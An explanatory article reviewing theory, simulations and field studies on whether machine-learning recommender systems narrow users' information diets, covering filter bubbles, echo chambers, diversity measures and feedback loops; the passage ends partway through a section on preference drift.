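# Do Machine-Learning Recommender Systems Inherently Create Filter Bubbles and Echo Chambers?

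## What filter bubbles, echo chambers and recommender systems are

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by a predicted score. The items can be news stories, videos, songs, products or posts from friends, and on large platforms a machine-learning model computes the score from records of people's past behaviour. Critics have argued since 2011 that these systems enclose people in a *filter bubble*, a narrowed range of information that a personalising system selects for a user. An older worry is the *echo chamber*, a social setting in which people mostly meet and reinforce views they already share. *Filter bubbles*, an encyclopedia entry (Miotto, Wan and Votta, 2025), connects the filter-bubble theory to machine-learning recommenders in particular. It lists polarization, radicalization and a fragmented public sphere among the feared results, and adds that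 empirical work has cast doubt on the existence and impact of the bubbles.

Part of that disagreement is about facts and part of it is about words. Both are easier to follow with the machinery in view.

### How a recommender works

Large platforms have too many items to run their best model on all of them, so they choose recommendations in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, describes the usual stages. Candidate generation cuts billions of items to a small subset, ranking scores that subset with a more sophisticated model, and re-ranking adjusts the order for business goals such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

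Collaborative filtering, a long-standing way to generate candidates, predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of users with similar histories. If many people who watched films A and B also watched C, the system offers C to someone who has watched only A and B. This method needs no information about the content of the films. A newer method trains two neural networks, one to turn a user's record into a list of numbers and one to do the same for an item, and picks the items whose numbers are closest to the user's. *OneMall* (2026), a paper on the shopping recommender of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, describes this "two-tower" design. OneMall's candidate model cannot use features that combine a user with a particular item, such as the user's past purchases with the same tag as that item. Its ranking model can use them, which makes its predictions much more accurate.

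Systems that people lump together as "the algorithm" choose posts from very different pools. Some reorder posts from sources the user already follows, while others can reach far beyond them. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, the main Facebook feed starts with posts by friends, Pages and groups that the user follows. A lightweight model picks roughly 500 of them, and further models then predict the user's reactions and rank the posts. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes the same steps, with about 700 posts passing the first cut and about 500 receiving a final score. A separate system suggests posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, drawing on a portion of all public content on Instagram, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*.

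Scoring means predicting reactions. Instagram's models estimate, among other things, how long a user will spend on a post, whether the user will skip it, and whether the user will send it to someone in a private message. Facebook's models estimate whether the user will follow a link off the site and how long the visit will last. The inputs are mostly traces of earlier behaviour, down to the number of seconds someone spent on status updates in the past 14 days. The system then has to merge its separate predictions into a single joint score. In its simplest form the merger is a weighted sum:

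score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + …

Each p is the predicted probability that user u will react to item i in a given way, and each w is the weight that the designers attach to that reaction. Changing the weights can change the ranking even when the predictions stay the same. If a like counts 1 and a share counts 5, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.25. It ranks below a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a share, which scores 0.35. With equal weights, the first post ranks higher.

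In the last step, re-ranking, Facebook's system tries to keep a "balanced mix of content types", which in Meta's example means that a user does not see several videos in a row. A feed can mix formats in this way even if every post takes the same side of an argument.

The platform then records how the user reacts. *OneMall* describes how Kuaishou turns each showing of an item to a user into one training example, which contains the features the model had and what the user did. Engineers train the model on these examples, and the updated model makes the next selection. This cycle, in which recommendations shape choices and those choices become training data, is the *feedback loop*.

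The records hold reactions only to items that the system chose to show. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers of the video feed on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, reports that ranking models in live use learn overwhelmingly from items that users saw. Yet the ranker scores hundreds of candidates per request, many of which users never see. Only 6.2% of what the feed showed came from categories that a user had not recently encountered. The engineers present this as a filter-bubble effect, but this figure alone doesn't show one, because it has no baseline for comparison, such as a chronological feed or the user's own searches.

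Taobao's ranker overestimated clicks by about 15% in categories unfamiliar to the user, compared with about 4% in familiar ones. Fan and colleagues explain that when a model has no data on how a person responds to a category, it relies on data from the category's typical viewers, who tend to be people who like it. Missing data therefore does not automatically lower the scores of unfamiliar items, and researchers have had to simulate many rounds of retraining to study the feedback loop's long-term effects.

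### Where the two terms came from

*From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) traces the worry to the 1950s, when the novelist Philip K. Dick imagined a "homeostatic newspaper" and the media researcher Joseph Klapper called mass communication an "agent of reinforcement". In the 1990s the technologist Nicholas Negroponte predicted the "Daily Me", a newspaper in which the reader picks every component in advance.

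Stray and colleagues credit the legal scholar Cass Sunstein with making "echo chamber" a popular term for the internet in 2001. In *Republic.com*, Sunstein (2001) asked whether the Daily Me, a news diet that each person designs alone, was good for democracy. *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001) lays out the argument at more length and focuses mainly on consumers' choices. Most of its examples are services on which people state what they want, such as a site where viewers tick the topics for a personal newscast and another where listeners build their own radio station. Sunstein argues that newspapers and broadcasters, for all their faults, show people stories they would not have asked for and give a large and varied public something in common, while the Daily Me does neither.

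Sunstein connected this to a finding from social psychology called group polarization. When like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. One explanation is that most of the arguments they hear support that view. Another is that people shift towards the dominant position to be well thought of.

Sunstein's 2007 essay, *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, describes a 2005 experiment in Colorado. Researchers put about 60 people into groups of five or six, with liberals from Boulder in some and conservatives from Colorado Springs in others. The groups discussed civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty for 15 minutes. In anonymous statements afterwards, members were more extreme in almost every case and agreed with one another more. This is evidence of how like-minded groups affect their members.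 Because the researchers chose the groups, the experiment cannot show whether people or software would sort people this way online.

In his 2007 essay, Sunstein had already moved beyond self-selection. He wrote that readers no longer needed to build a Daily Me because others could build one for them through collaborative filtering, based on what "people like you" tend to like. The common summary that Sunstein blames users while later writers blame machines is therefore a bit too simple.

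Eli Pariser, an internet activist who had helped run the campaigning organisation MoveOn, attributed filter bubbles mainly to algorithms. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he dated the "era of personalization" to 4 December 2009, when Google began tailoring everyone's search results using 57 signals such as location, browser and past searches. Pariser argued that such prediction engines create "a unique universe of information for each of us". Partisan magazines and niche cable channels had filtered information before, but he saw three differences. Each person is alone in the bubble, whereas a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, because the company does not disclose what it has guessed about the user. And people do not choose to enter the bubble in the way they choose to turn on Fox News.

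Pariser bases much of his opening case on two anecdotes. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, he asked two friends to search for "BP"; one got news of the spill and the other got investment information. Both were educated, left-leaning women in the American Northeast, so politics probably doesn't explain the difference. In the other anecdote, Pariser's conservative friends disappeared from his Facebook feed. He thinks this happened because Facebook had detected that he clicked more on his progressive friends' links. If so, his habits and Facebook's ranking rule produced the result together, and the anecdote alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

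Another difference is that Sunstein's echo chamber contains many people who become more alike, while Pariser originally described a filter bubble as containing one person and pulling that person away from everyone else.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen drew a different distinction, between not hearing other voices and not trusting them. An *epistemic bubble* is a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines someone whose whole network consists of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, and who hears all about the New York art scene but might miss the country's slide into fascism. The fault lies in the network's coverage rather than in any of its members. Pariser's filter bubble is one technological variety of epistemic bubble. Others arise when people choose friends or neighbourhoods that resemble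 them.

An *echo chamber* in Nguyen's sense is a community whose members share core beliefs that include reasons to distrust outsiders. The leading example comes from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose steady attacks on the mainstream media discredited rival sources before listeners encountered them. Contact with the missing evidence can pop a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber because the members have already learned to expect lies from outsiders.

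A ranking model can omit opposing views on its own, because ranking leaves things out. Distrust requires someone to make material that discredits outsiders and an audience to believe it, though a recommender may well deliver that material to the audience. A feed without opposing views is therefore evidence of a bubble, but it doesn't show whether there is an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, which can exist even when the feed is full of opposing views.

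Few writers keep to this distinction. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) calls Nguyen's clarification very influential but still finds the definitions in the research literature inconsistent. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2023), a review that reports evidence of filter bubbles, treats the two terms as two academic fields' names for the same phenomenon. In ordinary use, an echo chamber is a setting where people encounter and reinforce shared views, whether or not they distrust outsiders.

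### Three things that studies call a filter bubble

The problems with definitions also affect measurement. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), Albert, Leysen and colleagues examined what empirical researchers had measured under that name. They searched four databases for papers from 2011 to 2024 that combined "filter bubble" with a word for personalisation or exposure, and found 961, or 626 without duplicates. After screening, 116 empirical studies of recommender systems remained. The team coded 40 of these in four rounds of ten, recording which parts of the situation each study modelled, where it looked for the bubble and what it varied. They chose the first ten at random and the rest from kinds of work that still seemed underrepresented, such as research from outside computer science. They stopped when further papers added nothing new to the coding scheme. Another team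 member then applied the scheme to seven newer papers and found no need to change it.

The coding revealed three patterns. Some studies look for narrowed output, which Albert and colleagues call the "algorithmic exposure bubble", and examine only what the system shows users. For example, a 2023 study by Michiels and colleagues measured how much the recommendations on two news websites varied in topic and political content.

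Other studies look for narrowing in what people click, watch or buy after seeing recommendations. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon did this in 2024 with simulated users, tracking how varied each user's consumption was and how much it differed from other users'.

The remaining pattern is reinforced preferences, in which the user's preferences or beliefs narrow or harden. In 2022, Gausen, Luk and Guo simulated a social network under four curation algorithms with different objectives and tracked its members' preferences. A single snapshot cannot show a preference changing, and every study of this kind in the sample modelled repeated rounds of interaction between user and system. The concepts of filter bubble and echo chamber overlap most in this pattern. The outcome may look identical, and the two differ in whether the researcher attributes it mainly to the recommender or mainly to the user. Several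 studies measure more than one of the three patterns.

Albert and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the field's contradictory findings, because researchers who seem to disagree have often measured different things. That is plausible, and a 2025 review they cite, by Hartmann and colleagues, found that results in echo-chamber research varied with the definition. But Albert and colleagues did not sort the findings of their 40 studies by type of bubble, so it is still unknown how much of the disagreement differing definitions explain. They also criticise the literature for concentrating on the algorithm and neglecting interfaces, data and the people who run platforms. Some of that concentration may come from their own screening, which excluded papers that did not focus on recommender systems.

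Stray and colleagues had reached a similar division three years earlier. They proposed dropping the metaphors and measuring what a system shows, what users engage with and what users think, along with the effect of each on the next. They say the algorithm determines only how engagement affects what the system shows, and the other effects depend on psychology and society. They also insist that a narrow feed matters only if it changes what people think. But Nguyen's example suggests that a feed can also do harm by leaving beliefs unchanged, as when a reader never hears about the slide into fascism.

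### Measuring how narrow a diet is

For output and behaviour, researchers need a number for variety. *Individual diversity* is how varied the items are that one user sees or consumes, and a standard measure of it is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the user's items that belong to topic i, and entropy is measured in bits. A user who divides viewing evenly over four topics has an entropy of 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. A user who splits it 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has about 0.36 + 3 × 0.33, or roughly 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of topics, which is 4 for the first user and about 2.6 for the second, even though both view all four topics.

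Two accurate studies of the same feed can disagree if one measures the posts shown and the other measures the user's clicks. Suppose a system shows equal numbers of posts on four topics, and the user gives 70% of all clicks to one topic and 10% to each of the others. The study of posts will report an entropy of 2 bits and no narrowing, while the study of clicks will report 1.36 bits.

*Homogenisation* means that different users come to see or consume more similar items. Measures of each user's individual diversity can fail to detect this at all. For example, two users might each divide their viewing evenly among four topics, with no topic in common. If both then move to the same four topics, still evenly divided, each user's entropy remains 2 bits even though the two have become alike. Detecting the change requires comparing users, for example by subtracting their average individual entropy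 from the entropy of their pooled viewing. The difference measures the variety between users.

| Two users' viewing | Each user (bits) | Both pooled (bits) | Between users (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over four topics, none shared | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Even over the same four topics | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Same four topics, each user 70% on a different favourite | 1.357 | 1.722 | 0.365 |

Pariser feared a move from the middle row to the bottom row, where each person's range shrinks and the two people's viewing becomes less alike. A move from the top row to the middle row is close to the opposite complaint, that everybody ends up watching the same things. People make both complaints about recommenders, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

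Entropy also depends on the categories the researcher chooses. A reader who divides their reading evenly among four topics scores 2 bits, whether the articles all come from one partisan outlet or cover every side. Measuring entropy by political leaning would distinguish these two cases, but it would not show when someone who reads both parties' views reads about only one subject.

### Three readings of "inherent"

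The claim that recommenders inherently create filter bubbles can mean at least three things, and each requires a baseline for measuring the narrowing.

The broadest reading is that any system that learns from its users' behaviour will narrow their information, whatever its designers' goals and however they set it up, because the learning itself causes the narrowing. A single working system that learned from its users without narrowing their information would refute this claim.

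A more moderate reading is that, under ordinary goals and defaults, such systems narrow what users see. Those goals and defaults might include ranking items by predicted *engagement* (measured reactions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time) and doing little *exploration* (showing items the system is unsure about to learn whether the user likes them). On this reading, a system with unusual goals could avoid the effect without refuting the claim.

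On the narrowest reading, bubbles are created only by particular deployments, meaning one platform in one period, with its own catalogue, interface and users. A finding about one platform would then apply to another only to the extent that both share whatever produced the effect.

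## Retraining on choices the system has already shaped

A recommender can narrow what people consume even if their tastes never change. This can happen when engineers train it on people's past choices as if those choices reflected only their preferences, when the recommender's earlier selections also influenced what they chose. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) called this problem "algorithmic confounding" in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

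Suppose a user likes cooking and chess videos equally and clicks on half of each kind shown. The platform happens to start with 60 cooking videos and 40 chess videos, so the user clicks on 30 and 20. A model that only counts clicks will estimate that cooking makes up 60% of this user's interest. If the platform then fills the feed in the same 60:40 proportion, the mistake persists but doesn't grow. Many rankings, however, give the leading topic a larger share of the feed than its share of clicks, because the highest-scoring items take the top places. If each topic's share of the feed is proportional to the square of its share of clicks, cooking gets 69% of the next round, then 84%, then 96%, even though the user still likes both topics equally.

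Dividing clicks by showings would correct the mistake here, since the user clicks on half the videos shown from each topic. But the correction becomes unreliable once a topic has almost vanished from the feed, because there are few showings to learn from. Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated a system that learned from both accepted and rejected recommendations. It recommended one item at a time to each of 4,000 users with fixed tastes, and retrained after every round. When it always recommended the item with the highest predicted chance of acceptance, its errors shrank only slowly, and the same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. Mixing in some random items cut the errors to a small fraction of that level. This suggests that the damage comes partly from which data the system collects, as well as from how it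 uses them.

### Training once and training repeatedly

Later simulations regularly cite the one by Chaney and colleagues. It gives each user a fixed benefit, or utility, from each item:

V = P + Q

V is the total utility, P is the part that the user can foresee and Q is the part that the user cannot. The platform knows neither part. In every round, each user picks the item with the highest value of

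P × rank^(−0.8)

where rank is the item's place in the recommended list. This formula gives position a lot of influence. An item in tenth place keeps only about 16% of its weight, so an item with a foreseeable utility of 0.6 in tenth place loses to one with a utility of 0.1 in first place. The simulated users foresee 98% of an item's utility on average. They know almost exactly what they like, and the order of the list can still override it.

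Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users in each of ten artificial worlds. Ten new items arrived in every round, and nobody could choose the same item twice. The team compared six recommenders:

- Popularity ranked items by how many people had chosen them.
- Content filtering matched the attributes of items to each user's record.
- Social filtering used the choices of a user's connections.
- Matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering, described each user and each item with a short list of numbers learned from past choices.
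- A random recommender put the items in random order.
- An ideal recommender ranked items by the user's true utility.

On one schedule, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, then the team trained each recommender once and observed 50 more rounds. On the other, the team started training after 10 rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

To measure homogenisation, they paired each user with the person the recommender represented as most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two people have each chosen 50 items and share 10 of them, the overlap is 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the team subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations.

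After a single training, pairs of users soon became slightly more alike than the ideal, then returned to it. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap above the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Pairs of users chosen at random also became too alike. Popularity had the largest effect on these pairs and content filtering the smallest, with social filtering and matrix factorisation in between. Users who got less utility relative to the ideal generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour.

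The model trained once had 50 rounds of choices that no recommendation had influenced, while the repeatedly trained model started with 10. Some of the extra homogenisation may therefore come from having less initial data, rather than from retraining. Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting the recorded choices to correct for the recommender's influence. In a preliminary test with repeated training, this raised utility and reduced homogenisation, which suggests that retraining is harmful mainly when nobody corrects the data.

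They also conclude that users come to consume "a more narrow range of items", but their measures don't establish that for individuals. Overlap measures what different users have in common. Every simulated user picks one new item per round, so all users finish with the same number of different items, and the team did not measure how similar each user's items were to one another.

In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) ran a simulation that started from real ratings on the film site MovieLens. They used more than a thousand descriptive tags to calculate the distance in content between a user's films. The average distance fell from 6.75 before the simulation to 6.30 after ten rounds, or about 7%. But the simulated users accepted every recommendation and gave it exactly the rating the model had predicted, so the model's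 only new training data were its own predictions. Real users reject some recommendations, which could slow or stop the narrowing.

The loop can also increase *popularity concentration*, meaning that a growing share of all consumption goes to a small set of items. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, give a short derivation. Suppose a dataset has D records, and the recommended items are more popular than the average record by an amount θ. If users accept K recommendations, the average popularity in the data rises by

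Kθ / (D + K)

With a million records, 100,000 accepted recommendations and a gap of 11 points, the average rises by 1 point, and the next round of recommendations starts from that higher average. The argument holds only if θ is positive, so the recommender must already favour popular items.

Mansoury and colleagues ran three algorithms for 20 rounds on ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. In all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the share of the catalogue that was recommended to anyone fell. The recorded genre preferences of men and women converged, and women's moved further from their starting point, probably because men had supplied three quarters of the ratings. The simulation did not model changes in taste, so only the recorded preferences changed. It also assumed that users could find films only through the recommender.

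### Variety within a user and differences between users

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, separated the two quantities that overlap measures cannot tell apart. In their simulation, genre is a position on a line. Each user has a favourite position p, and each item has a genre g and a quality q. The user's utility from an item is

U = q − |p − g|

so an excellent item far from someone's favourite genre can be worth as much as a mediocre one nearby. Users have only rough estimates of quality and genre, and they combine these with a signal from the recommender. In each run, 1,000 users each consumed one item per round for 100 rounds, and the team ran every setting 15 times.

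Anwar and colleagues defined the filter-bubble effect as the variation between users divided by the variation within users. They measured variation between users as the variance of each user's average genre. They measured variation within users by calculating the variance of the genres each person consumed and averaging it over everyone.

Three of their algorithms learned from past consumption. One reported how many people had consumed an item, another gave more weight to people with similar histories, and a third combined both signals. Compared with no recommendation, all three greatly reduced the differences between users but barely changed how varied each user's consumption was on average. Most users' tastes lay near the middle of the line, so items there were consumed most and then received the strongest signals, which drew people with unusual tastes towards the middle. Average variety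 stayed about the same because people near the middle consumed a narrower range of genres while people with unusual tastes consumed a wider one.

These algorithms weaken filter bubbles as Anwar and colleagues define them. But if the variance between users falls from 4 to 1 while the variance within users stays at 2, the filter-bubble effect drops from 2 to 0.5. The average person's range would be no wider, so this drop would not address worries about narrow individual diets.

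The opposite happened when the recommender revealed every item's true genre. People kept closer to their favourites, chose from a narrower range and resembled one another less. In this model, the users whose range narrowed most were well-informed people choosing what they liked, and their recommender did not learn from past choices.

### Two simulated years on Amazon and Last.fm

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, built a more realistic simulation to address conflicting findings. Some studies find that recommenders widen the range of what each person consumes but reduce the variety of what all users consume in total, a pattern known as the diversity paradox. Others find that each person's consumption narrows.

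The team used two sets of real records. The first contains Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020 and, after filtering, covers 1,021 users and 1,448 items. These items seem to be product categories rather than single products, since the paper gives examples such as "coffee". The second set contains listening records from the music service Last.fm from 2006 to 2008 and covers 366 users and 9,254 artists. The team trained and tested the recommenders on the first six months of each set. The simulation then ran for 24 monthly periods, or epochs, and each simulated user made as many choices per day as the corresponding real user had.

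An *adoption rate* controls how much the recommender influences these choices. At a rate of 0.8, a user has an 80% chance of picking from a list of 20 recommendations, where higher-scoring items are more likely to be picked. Otherwise the user picks from a separate set that represents independent choice. In that set, 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% come from the user's most frequent past choices, and 20% are random items the user has never tried. The probability of each pick depends on the item's popularity, a bonus for rare items and some randomness.

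At the end of each month, the team retrained the recommender on the accumulated choices. In the second year, they used the latest 12 months plus the initial data. They tested adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 with eight algorithms, and repeated each combination five times. Six use collaborative filtering. They range from ItemKNN, which recommends items that tend to occur together in people's histories, to neural networks that work on the whole graph of users and items. The other two algorithms also use descriptions of users and items.

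Barlacchi and colleagues measured individual diversity with the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality, so a higher value means less diversity. The coefficient is 0 if someone has consumed every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all their consumption goes to one of many items. They calculated a second coefficient from the total consumption of each item to measure popularity concentration, and tracked the average overlap between users.

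| Measure | Comparison | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Higher adoption, end of run | Little change or somewhat higher | Clearly higher |
| Individual diversity | Later months, same adoption | Falls steadily | Falls, then levels off |
| Popularity concentration | Higher adoption, end of run | Generally rises | Changes little |
| Popularity concentration | Later months, same adoption | Rises, then slows | Rises, then slows |
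| Overlap between users | Higher adoption, end of run | Rises, more than doubling for three algorithms | At most about 15% higher |
| Overlap between users | Later months, same adoption | Rises markedly | Almost flat |

The first two rows conflict. After two years, people who relied more on recommendations generally consumed more diverse items, especially on Last.fm. Yet at any fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell from month to month. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that adoption sets the starting level of diversity but has little effect on how it changes afterward. They call the apparent gains from recommendations "illusory" and attribute the decline to the feedback loop.

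### Does the loop cause the decline?

The two results are compatible. If, for example, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.5 to 0.6 for people who ignore recommendations and from 0.4 to 0.5 for people who follow them, both groups would become less diverse, but the followers would still be more diverse at the end. Measuring the recommender's effect requires comparing people with and without its influence at the same moment, which the end-of-run comparison does and the trend over time does not. "Illusory" therefore seems the wrong word for the gains, at least within the simulation.

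Barlacchi and colleagues report that individual diversity fell at all five adoption rates they tested, one of which was zero. At zero adoption, the recommender keeps retraining but nobody takes its suggestions, so it cannot affect what anyone consumes, and something else must cause the decline.

The habit that the team built into independent choice may explain some of the decline in diversity, but not the decline at an adoption rate of 1, where people never choose independently. Since 40% of the options come from a person's own most frequent past choices, each return to a favourite helps keep it among the options next time. This could well reduce diversity without any recommender. Habit may cause the decline at low adoption rates and the feedback loop at high ones, although it would be a coincidence if two separate mechanisms produced such similar curves.

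The measure might produce some of the decline at every adoption rate. The paper's definition counts everything in a person's consumption history, so the coefficient appears to be cumulative. A listener who alternates between a favourite artist and one they have never played before would have a Gini coefficient of 0.17 after 4 plays, 0.41 after 20 and 0.48 after 100. The coefficient rises even though the listener's behaviour stays the same and the number of artists they have heard grows from 3 to 51. The Last.fm curves have the same shape, rising quickly and then flattening out, though a real narrowing that slowed down would also look like this.

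To help separate these explanations, the team could remove past favourites from the independent options at zero adoption, stop retraining the recommender at full adoption, and calculate the coefficient from each month's choices alone. The paper reports none of these tests. It shows the individual algorithms' curves only at adoption rates of 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise averages them. The evidence so far doesn't establish that retraining reduces individual diversity.

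*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2020), an earlier simulation study of how people decide what to consume, also found that users chose increasingly similar items over time even without recommendations. Recommendations reduced this narrowing but made different users' choices more alike.

The evidence that recommenders affect the whole population is firmer, because on Amazon those effects grow with adoption. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini coefficient for items rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. In one comparison between adoption rates of 0.2 and 0.8, purchases of coffee rose 36% while purchases of every other item shown fell, in one case by 86%. On Last.fm, the same algorithm left the distribution of listeners across artists almost unchanged. It made individual consumption look more even, which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute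 to people spreading their plays differently among artists they already knew.

ItemKNN behaved differently. On Last.fm it shifted listening toward less popular artists, slightly reduced the overlap between users, and gave the largest gains in both individual and collective diversity at full adoption. Like the others, it learns from behaviour and retrains on choices it has influenced, so this result counts against the broadest reading of "inherent", on which any system that learns from its users must narrow what they consume. However, it is only a simulated counterexample, and its baseline model of independent choice already favours hits and old favourites.

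### What MovieLens and Spotify users did

Much earlier, researchers had seen in real data that people's consumption narrowed without recommendations. *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) followed users of MovieLens, which recommends films based on people's ratings. Tien Nguyen (2014), not the philosopher cited earlier, presented the work and explains the method in a summary. The team discarded each user's first 15 ratings and the three months after them, which gave users time to learn the site and the site time to gather data on their tastes. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films were.

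They then compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any. Both groups' films became less varied over time, but the decline was smaller among users who took recommendations. The recommendations also became slightly less varied. Tien Nguyen concludes that narrowing is "just the natural state of developing preferences" and that recommenders can counteract it.

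The data don't fully support that conclusion, because people chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may already have been more curious about unfamiliar films. The study does show why a decline over time is weak evidence against a recommender. Anyone who looked only at the people who followed recommendations would have seen their range shrink and could easily have blamed the system.

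In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed the listening of more than 100 million users of the music-streaming service over four weeks in July 2019. They mapped songs so that those that often share a playlist lie close together, then measured how tightly each person's songs clustered. For the vast majority of users, recommended songs were less diverse than the songs they found themselves. People whose listening had become more diverse since July 2018 had also tended to move away from recommended music.

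Anderson and colleagues make clear that this is an association. People may use recommendations when they want similar music and search for themselves when they want something different. The category of recommended music also includes radio stations, charts and editor-curated playlists, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of machine learning.

Their data also show that broad listeners tend to remain broader than others over time, but not whether listeners as a whole are narrowing. Users' diversity scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.56 with their scores a year later, and the team calls musical diversity very stable. For this comparison, however, they ranked each user against others who listened about as much, so the ranks would not have changed if everyone's listening had narrowed by the same amount.

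A randomised experiment gives better evidence of cause. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app showed all of them ten suggested podcasts near the top of its home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts from each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country.

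Personalisation increased the number of podcasts streamed by 29%. Among people who streamed at least one, individual diversity, measured as entropy over 13 podcast categories, was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions. Differences between users were 6% greater. Pariser feared this pattern, in which each person's range narrows and people become less alike.

The drop in individual diversity is hard to interpret because personalisation also changed who listened. With personalisation, 36% more people tried a podcast, and these newcomers may have had different habits. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, and still found a fall. When they instead counted everyone and gave non-listeners an entropy of zero, average diversity rose by 21%. The shelf also disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed a podcast, so the experiment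 mostly covers people's first few choices. Some of the fall may also have occurred because people streamed podcasts with fewer category labels.

These results are the opposite of those in the simulations, where learning from past behaviour made people more alike. The difference is probably partly due to the baseline. The comparison group in the experiment saw popularity lists, which push everyone in a demographic group towards the same ten podcasts, so almost any personalisation would make listeners look less alike by comparison. Chaney and colleagues compared their recommenders with ideal recommendations, and Anwar and colleagues compared theirs with no recommendations. The baseline may also explain why personalisation spread Spotify's podcast streams more evenly over the catalogue, while concentration on popular items grew in the simulation by Mansoury and colleagues.

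The experiment did not test the feedback loop either, because Spotify computed both lists from earlier data and never updated them during the two weeks. The results show the effect of one round of personalisation, before the model is retrained on the choices it has influenced. The differences between the groups shrank quickly or disappeared after the experiment, so there was little sign of lasting preference drift, a change in what users want caused by what they have been shown. Spotify later gave the personalised shelf to both groups, which would also have helped remove any remaining difference.

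Holtz and colleagues contrast their findings with a randomised experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), which measured how introducing a recommender changed what people bought. Individual diversity stayed the same or rose, while the diversity of all purchases combined fell. This is close to what the simulations predict when a recommender is compared with no recommender. Holtz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the algorithm, setting and diversity measure.

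Later data on music streaming suggest that the effect also depends on the listener. *Follow the guides* (2021) divided users of a streaming platform into four types and compared algorithmic recommendations with editorial ones. The two could have opposite effects on the diversity of listening, depending strongly on the type of user. The study also found that French radio stations over the same period usually repeated songs more than the streaming users did, but often played more songs by less popular artists.

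## When recommendations change what people want

Most of the simulations discussed so far kept users' tastes fixed, so any narrowing came from the data and the ranking. Preference drift, in which recommendations change the tastes themselves, would be harder to correct. If cooking videos make a person like cooking more, reweighting the click records can't restore the earlier taste.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind worked out mathematically when such drift would grow without limit. They use "echo chamber" for repeated exposure reinforcing a user's interest and "filter bubble" for the system's narrow selection, and they analyse the two separately.

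### One item, shown forever

In this model, a user's interest in item a at step t is a number, μₜ(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. The system shows the user some items, and the user clicks on each one or doesn't. Both the user's interest and the system's estimate of it can then change. For example, interest might rise after a click and fall when the user passes the item over.

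The distance between the user's current and original interests is

Dₜ = √( Σₐ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² )

Interest is *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1, this distance eventually exceeds every bound, even if it repeatedly falls back (lim sup Dₜ = ∞). It is *strongly degenerate* if the distance eventually rises above each bound and stays above it (lim Dₜ = ∞).

To find out when this happens, Jiang and colleagues take the recommender out. The platform shows the same item at every step, and all that matters is how the user responds to seeing it again. The simplest version is a straight-line rule:

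μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k) μₜ + b

Here k sets how much the change depends on present interest, and b is a constant push.

| k | b | Interest at start | After 10 exposures | After 30 exposures | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 17.4 | Rises without limit |
| 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −2.6 | −17.4 | Falls without limit |
| −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.04 | Fades to 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | Settles at 5 |

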